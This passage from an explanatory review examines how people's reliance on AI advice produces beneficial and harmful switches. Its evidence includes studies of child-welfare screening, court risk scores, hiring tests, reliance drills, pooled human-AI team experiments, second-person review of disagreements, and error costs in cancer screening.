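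De-Arteaga and colleagues judge the staff's decisions by two standards. The first is the recalculated score, so advice is wrong if the model would have given a different score with the right inputs. This identifies the errors caused by the fault, but not those the model makes when it works properly. The second is whether the social worker who visited the family opened a case. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case after more than half of the investigations where the score was too low and after 15 percent of the others. The staff therefore seem to have had good reasons for overriding the low scores.

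Nobody visits a family when hotline staff decide not to investigate, so the second standard doesn't apply to the most worrying harmful switches, in which a low score leads someone to leave a child in danger. The recalculated scores are somewhat reassuring, because staff investigated cases that belonged in the highest-risk category about equally often whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

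Needless investigations are harder to rule out. The 57 percent investigation rate isn't a harmful switch rate, because staff would have investigated many of those families without any score. It is higher than the overall rate of 45 percent, but families whom the program wrongly placed in the top category may have had above-average risks anyway.

The results may also depend on conditions that many workplaces lack. The staff could look up the correct records themselves, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who start the job after the tool is introduced would do as well.

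### Judges and hiring managers

Courts use similar scores to help judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarize research in which the scores reduced detention less than supporters had expected, or not at all, largely because judges varied widely in how often they followed the scores. A 2019 study by Albright, which they cite, found that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

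These studies measure how often judges depart from the advice, not whether they are right to. A judge who releases a defendant may later learn that the person missed a court date or was arrested again. If the judge detains someone despite a low score, no one can observe whether that person would have appeared in court and avoided arrest. Where courts assign cases at random, researchers can partly address this problem by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, who release some of the people that strict judges would have detained. The comparison can show which judges decide better on average, but not whether the score changed a particular decision.

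Mistakes in the advice provide firmer evidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on Maryland courts, where human errors made some sentencing recommendations incorrect. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offenses. Researchers could identify an error without deciding what sentence was just, because they compared the recommendation with the one the judge should have received.

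Managers who overrule a hiring test can be wrong too. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that introduced tests for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. They compared managers with similar pools of applicants and judged their hiring by how long new employees stayed in the job. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations hired employees who left sooner.

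This suggests that many of the managers' exceptions were mistakes. It is evidence of missed corrections rather than harmful switches, since a manager who rejects a good candidate because of a poor test score is following the test and doesn't count as making an exception. The comparison also uses managers' averages, so some exceptions may have been excellent, and length of stay doesn't measure how well people worked.

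### Recording first judgments on a sample of cases

An employer that wants to count harmful switches could hide the AI's advice on a random sample of cases until the employee has entered an answer. The advice would then appear, so the patient or applicant would still benefit from it. The selection has to be unpredictable, or people might take more care over the cases they expect to be in the sample. The employer should also compare final decisions on these cases with decisions on the rest, because committing to an answer may change how people use advice.

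The staff time needed to measure harmful switching depends on how common harm opportunities are. If they make up 2 percent of cases, a sample of 5,000 cases would contain about 100, enough to estimate a harmful switch rate of 30 percent to within about 9 percentage points. Recording the first judgments would take about 42 hours at half a minute per case.

A sample of this size would be too small to study missed cancers. The San Francisco radiologists found only 34 cancers that the software hadn't marked, or one in every 3,100 mammograms. Collecting 100 such harm opportunities would take more than 300,000 first readings, so a screening program would have to record nearly all its first readings and perhaps combine them with those of other programs.

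Scoring the answers raises ethical as well as practical problems. Doctors can't take biopsies from healthy-looking women just to complete a dataset. They can ask independent experts to review a random sample of disagreements, and they can check the patients' later records, but both methods miss some errors. Delaying the AI's advice would be wrong in an emergency. Staff may also fear that a correct first answer they abandoned will come up in a lawsuit or performance review, so they may defend their first answers too stubbornly. An employer would need to promise not to use the records for discipline.

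A less intrusive option is to run the AI without showing anyone its output. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes such a trial of Google's mammography system, covering 9,266 cases at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service. Because radiologists don't see the AI's output, their decisions are true first judgments. Once the outcomes are known, researchers can work out how often only the person is right and how often only the AI is. They can't learn how people would respond to the advice, although they could combine these shares with switch rates from experiments. The British trial also showed that the system's threshold for suspicious images needed adjustment to suit the new sites, a problem that counting switches would not have fixed.

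### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing staff with deliberate errors, much as companies send fake scam emails to see whether employees click on a dangerous link. In a reliance drill, investigators secretly insert a mistake into the AI's advice, either by hand or by instructing a language model to mislead the user. Users pass if they notice and reject the mistake.

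The main example is a doctor who uses AI to draft replies to patients. As a test, about one draft in a thousand would contain a small but important medical error. The system would block the email if the doctor tried to send it, and investigators would explain the test afterwards. Doctors who missed the error would get a warning at first, and perhaps a training course if they kept failing.

A failed drill isn't necessarily a harmful switch. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem the person would have solved better alone, but the drill doesn't show what the person would have done alone. Asking people for a first judgment before some drills would solve this, though it might make them suspicious.

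Drills are also a weak measure of individual performance. A doctor who sends 50 emails a day would face about 12 drills a year, and even one who catches 90 percent of errors would have a 72 percent chance of failing at least one. Pooling results across a department would be far more informative and would make the exercise feel less like a trap.

Hunter and colleagues discuss several ways drills could backfire. Employees may become anxious, or avoid the tests by using unmonitored AI tools. They may also start to reject good advice. In the earlier 1,000-case example, suppose that drills made the person 10 percentage points less likely to accept any advice that contradicted their judgment. They would make 10 fewer harmful switches but also 20 fewer beneficial ones, so their accuracy would fall by one percentage point. A fair program would therefore also check whether staff accept correct advice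 that they initially disagree with.

The main ethical problem is that someone may act on a planted error before investigators can stop them. Hunter and colleagues would let doctors suspend drills when a case is urgent. They rule out live drills in settings such as nuclear command, where they recommend separate training exercises. Those exercises are safer but less realistic, since people who know they are in training may check more carefully.

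There is also no good evidence yet that drills improve decisions. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work alone, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice plus one or two drills with feedback. If the third group resisted more wrong advice but scored no better overall, the students would only have exchanged harmful switches for missed corrections.

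## Pooled studies and the net value of human-AI teams

A single experiment's result depends heavily on the cases and AI system the researchers chose. Pooling many experiments averages out some of these choices. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to measure the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, with enough detail to calculate how much the results varied.

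To compare different kinds of tasks, they expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, corrected for small samples. A *g* of 0.5 means the team scored half a standard deviation above the baseline.

| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
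| The same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, people stronger than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, AI stronger than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Which comparison matters depends on the alternative to the team. If the law requires a doctor to make every diagnosis, the AI can't work alone, so the hospital should compare the team with doctors working alone. Comparing teams with the better of the two is also slightly unfair to teams, because researchers identify the better one after seeing the results, and part of its lead may be luck.

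In the decision tasks, which produced about 85 percent of the results, people chose from a fixed set of options. Harmful switches can happen in such tasks and may have contributed to the negative result. In the creation tasks, people produced open-ended work such as text or images. The average for these tasks is based on only 34 results.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the team 69 percent. People could have reached 69 percent by following the AI in a random 78 percent of disagreements, so they didn't need to recognize good advice to get that score. On bird photographs, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the team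 90 percent, a score the team couldn't have reached without some ability to tell good advice from bad.

### Newer pooled results

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, ran a similar analysis on experiments with generative AI, such as language models. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35), although the two analyses have almost no studies in common.

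The comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone rests on 171 results, fewer than one in ten, because most researchers did not test the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to −0.20. The comparison with people alone may be too favorable, since smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The results also combine measures of accuracy, speed and creative quality.

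The automated process seems fairly reliable, though the checks were small. A model from a different company reviewed samples of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90 percent of the decisions about abstracts and 83 percent of those about full papers. It found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the extracted data.

Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, although they made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Neither finding shows causation, because experiments that divide the work or offer explanations may differ from the others in many other ways.

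There is much less evidence on doctors using language models. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies up to June 2025, and just two measured diagnostic accuracy comparably. Their combined estimate is that doctors with a model are 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the 95 percent interval, from 0.08 to 32.74, is too wide to show whether the model helps or harms. Scores for diagnosis and treatment planning rose by 4.9 points on average, also from only two studies.

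None of these analyses counts switches, so they can't show how many correct judgments people lost along the way.

### Switches across ten datasets

For *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and other researchers pooled ten datasets of individual answers from earlier experiments. The datasets contain 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people, including the clinicians from the melanoma study. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer and growths in the bowel, spotting deepfake videos, judging online reviews and predicting rearrests.

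The AI was right 77 percent of the time. In 21 percent of all cases it was right and the person alone was wrong, and people adopted its answer in 34 percent of those. In another 13 percent it was wrong and the person was right, and people kept their correct answer in 80 percent of those. Out of every 100 decisions, this gives approximately:

- 7 beneficial switches (21 × 0.34)
- 3 harmful switches (13 × 0.20)
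- 14 missed corrections (21 × 0.66)

Before rounding, the net gain is 4.5 percentage points, which would raise accuracy from about 69 percent to between 73 and 74 percent, still below the AI's 77 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern. Missed corrections account for most of the shortfall.

The paper's own accuracy estimates imply a smaller gain. People with advice were about 5.5 points more accurate than people alone when the AI was right, and about 5.3 points less accurate when it was wrong. Weighting these differences by how often the AI was right gives a net gain of about 3 points.

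How the researchers measured switching may explain part of this difference. In six datasets, the same people answered with and without advice, so the researchers could see who changed their answer. In the other four (beer reviews, book reviews, hotel reviews and news headlines), different people saw the advice, and the researchers inferred acceptance by comparing the two groups on each case. If the group with advice agreed with the AI less often than the control group, they set the acceptance rate to zero. This inflates both switch rates, because chance differences toward the AI's answer counted as acceptance while chance differences away from it counted as zero.

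Even the six direct comparisons may include some changes that the advice didn't cause. The bowel specialists, for instance, waited at least two weeks between their two readings.

### Letting a second person settle disagreements

Since people so often keep a wrong answer when the AI contradicts it, the paper proposes a method that doesn't require anyone to change their mind. It is called the hybrid confirmation tree:

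1. A person and an AI judge the case independently.
2. If they agree, their shared answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without AI advice, and this answer decides.

The method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person advice, with a 95 percent interval from 3.73 to 5.27. It was more accurate in all ten datasets, though by less than a point on beer reviews. The next table compares the two approaches per 100 cases, using the paper's averages.

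| Outcome | One person with advice | Second person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first judgments corrected | 7.1 | 14.9 |
| Wrong first judgments left standing | 13.9 | 6.1 |
| Correct first judgments overturned | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| Net gain | 4.5 | 8.0 |

(The net gains differ by 3.5 points instead of 4.45 because they come from rounded averages.)

The second person overturned more than twice as many correct judgments as AI advice did, but rejecting the method for those losses alone would mean rejecting the more accurate one. When the AI was wrong, the method was 11.9 points less accurate than a person with advice and 17.2 points less accurate than a person alone. It did better overall because the AI was usually right, and in those cases it was 10.4 points more accurate than a person with advice. If the two gaps between the method and a person with advice stayed the same, the method's advantage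 would disappear once the AI's accuracy fell to about 53 percent.

By these averages, the method was right about 77 percent of the time, about the same as the AI alone. It appeals mainly to organizations that need a person to approve every decision.

This approach also takes more work, because a second person had to step in for about 34 percent of cases on average, ranging from 20 to 49 percent across datasets. That comes to seven or eight additional human judgments for each additional correct decision. The extra work might be justified for cancer diagnoses, but probably not for hotel reviews.

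The second person's accuracy matters too. Pairing people with someone from the least accurate third of participants produced results 1 to 3 points worse than AI advice did, while pairing them with someone from the most accurate third produced results 6 to 17 points better. An organization could therefore reserve its best experts for disagreements.

Explanations did little to close the gap. The datasets included 16 conditions in which the AI explained its answers, and the method was more accurate than advice with explanations in 11 of them. It was less accurate in three, all involving fake hotel reviews. Without help, people identified these correctly only 51 percent of the time, which is close to guessing, so their judgments had little to add.

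No one in these experiments used the method. The researchers simulated it by combining answers that people had given separately. Someone who knows that a colleague and an AI disagree might take more care, or might try to guess which answer came from the AI. Some of the method's advantage must also come from having another person, so a fairer comparison would let the person who gets AI advice consult a colleague too.

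*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, compares the method with a majority vote among three people. In six datasets, the method was up to 10 points more accurate than the vote and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgments.

### Recognizing good advice and being willing to take it

*Beyond AI advice* draws on signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, to explain why people perform weakly with AI advice. When an AI contradicts someone, the person forms an impression of how credible its answer is. Correct advice tends to seem more credible than wrong advice, but the impressions overlap. The model represents the impressions of correct and wrong advice as two bell curves of equal width, and assumes that the person accepts any advice that seems credible enough to pass a certain threshold.

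The beneficial switch rate *g* and the harmful switch rate *h* are then enough to calculate two quantities (this *g* has nothing to do with Hedges' *g*):

- Discrimination, *d′* = *z*(*g*) − *z*(*h*)
- Response bias, *c* = −½[*z*(*g*) + *z*(*h*)]

The function *z* turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 16 percent becomes about −1. Discrimination is the distance between the curves. It is 0 for someone who can't tell good advice from bad. A positive response bias means the person is reluctant to take advice. Discrimination and response bias roughly correspond to the discrimination loss and reliance loss that Guo and colleagues measure.

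With the average rates of 34 and 20 percent, *d′* is 0.43 and *c* is 0.63. People had some ability to recognize good advice but were quite reluctant to take any advice. We can use the model to estimate what would happen if they became more willing to take advice without getting better at judging it. All figures are per 100 cases.

| Willingness to follow the AI | Beneficial switches | Harmful switches | Net gain |
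|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 7.1 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| No bias either way (*c* = 0) | 12.3 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Best possible threshold | 19.1 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Always follow the AI | 21.0 | 13.0 | 8.0 |

At the best threshold, the net gain nearly doubles while harmful switches become four times as common. A campaign to reduce harmful switches would therefore move these people away from the best threshold. Even at that threshold, the team would be only half a percentage point more accurate than the AI alone. People would have to get better at judging the advice to gain a larger advantage. If *d′* rose to 1, the best threshold would bring accuracy to about 80 percent.

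The model correctly predicted which approach would be more accurate in 37 of 41 comparisons. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers estimated the switch rates from the same data, and those rates, together with the accuracies of people and AI, largely determine the accuracy with advice.

### A stronger AI

If the AI made half as many errors in the pooled data, both on cases people get right and on cases they get wrong, and people switched as often as before, its accuracy would rise from 77 to 88.5 percent. Harmful switches would fall from 2.6 to 1.3 per 100 cases, beneficial ones would rise from 7.1 to 8.8, and the net gain would grow from 4.5 to 7.5 points. But the team would trail the AI by 12 points instead of 3.5, because people would still reject most of its corrections.

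The ChatBench data that Kong and colleagues analyzed fit this pattern. Online workers using the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, were about as accurate as the model alone (79.5 percent against 78.7). Workers using GPT-4o scored 85.1 percent, below the 88.4 percent that GPT-4o scored alone.

Kong and colleagues' model also predicts when an AI alone will be more accurate than a human-AI team. Suppose a person is right 70 percent of the time alone, already has half of the AI's evidence and treats all of it as new. If she takes the AI's evidence at face value, the AI will outperform the team once it is about 75 percent accurate. If she gives the evidence half that weight, the threshold drops to about 73 percent. Distrusting an AI therefore protects people when its advice is poor, but makes them lose more of the benefit when its advice is good.

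### Errors that people and AI share

Two partners who make the same mistakes can't correct each other. Suppose a person is right 69 percent of the time, an AI is right 77 percent of the time, and the person switches at the average rates. If their errors were unrelated, the net gain would be 4.9 points, and someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right 93 percent of the time. If instead the person was wrong in every case that the AI got wrong, there would be no harm opportunities and so no harmful switches, but the net gain would fall to 2.7 points and the team could never beat the AI. A low number of harmful switches can therefore mean that the person has little to contribute.

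Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that people were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions. The AI alone scored 68.9 percent, so always choosing the correct answer when the two disagreed would have raised the score to almost 78 percent. Their method of combining the answers scored 69.3 percent. The method used the AI's confidence to decide when to ask a person, but the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right.

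When people had the AI's help on questions where it had low confidence, their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the AI's 37.7. The gain came mainly from adopting correct suggestions, and catching the AI's mistakes contributed little.

The potential gain was larger in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), which compares the most common answer among three people with the answers of two language models. For each model, people were right and the model was wrong on about 13 percent of all items. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models. A person may therefore add more than another AI would as a second opinion on an AI's answer, even if the person is slightly less accurate.

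How much people's errors differ from AI's depends on the task. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study with over 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI systems outperformed groups of only people or only AI because people and AI made different errors. In forecasting, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people's errors and language models' errors were strongly correlated. Instructing the models to reason differently from people did not reliably help.

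Shared errors also weaken the method in which a second person settles disagreements. In simulations by Berger and colleagues, this method was most likely to beat both the AI and a human majority vote when people and AI were similarly accurate and made different mistakes. It never beat both when everyone made nearly the same mistakes.

### When some errors cost more than others

Because some errors do more harm than others, we can multiply the number of beneficial switches by the average harm each prevents, then subtract the number of harmful switches multiplied by the average harm each causes. With 7.1 beneficial and 2.6 harmful switches per 100 cases, advice is worth having unless the average harmful switch causes more than about 2.7 times as much harm as the average beneficial switch prevents.

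That can easily happen if beneficial and harmful switches occur in different kinds of cases. In the 1,000-case example, 100 beneficial switches and 30 harmful ones raised accuracy from 70 to 77 percent. Suppose the cases are cancer scans, and the AI is good at dismissing harmless spots but also dismisses some early tumors, and a missed cancer does as much harm as ten false alarms.

| | Doctor alone | Change from beneficial switches | Change from harmful switches | Doctor with AI |
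|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 40 | −10 | +24 | 54 |
| False alarms | 260 | −90 | +6 | 176 |
| All errors | 300 | −100 | +30 | 230 |
| Harm, in false alarms | 660 | −190 | +246 | 716 |

The doctor makes 70 fewer errors, but total harm rises by 8 percent. Most of the beneficial switches spare someone a needless test, while most of the harmful ones leave a cancer untreated. The advice does more harm than good whenever a missed cancer is worse than six false alarms. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would see a clear success, but it would notice the problem if it counted switches separately for patients with and without cancer.

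AI advice can also be beneficial overall when it causes more harmful switches than beneficial ones. The alerts in the German mammography study had this effect, but few people would dispute that finding a cancer matters more than avoiding 1.7 needless recalls.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend performance measures that account for how likely and how harmful different errors are. They add that keeping people involved may be worthwhile even when an AI is more accurate on average, if those people prevent rare but very harmful mistakes. Experts may also adjust to the severity of errors themselves. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) models a setting in which missing a disease is three times as bad as a false alarm. Its experts are less willing to drop a diagnosis when the AI disagrees and more willing to accept advice that a disease is present. People who behaved like this would make fewer of the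 most harmful switches, those from a correct diagnosis to a missed disease, but they would also keep more of their false alarms.

Harmful switches may hurt one organization while the advice benefits another. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) describes an invented clinic that uses AI to help doctors find cancer. Per 1,000 patients, the doctors find 25 cancers they would have missed without the AI and miss 10 they would have found. They also avoid 90 false alarms but raise 70 new ones. Accuracy rises from 76.5 to 80 percent, and the value of the clinic's decisions rises from 0.18 to 0.40 on a scale that penalizes missed cancers heavily.

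But a missed cancer often leads to an investigation, which may conclude that the doctor would have found it without the AI. Lehner and Yeo set the chance of this at 80 percent and add a heavy penalty for lawsuits and damage to the doctor's reputation. They assume that cancers found because of the AI are recognized as such only 1 percent of the time, since nobody investigates a correct diagnosis. After these adjustments, the clinic's score is 0.15, lower than without the AI. The numbers are made up, but the imbalance is realistic, so a clinic could reasonably decide against a system that would help its patients.

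How doctors use the AI affects this result. In one of Lehner and Yeo's simulations, doctors accepted the AI's answer whenever it was confident, and the clinic was worse off. In another, they accepted its confident findings of cancer but ignored its confident all-clears, so it could no longer cause them to miss a cancer. The clinic was then better off. When the doctors' mistakes differed most from the AI's, this second rule gave up about 15 percent of the benefit from better decisions.
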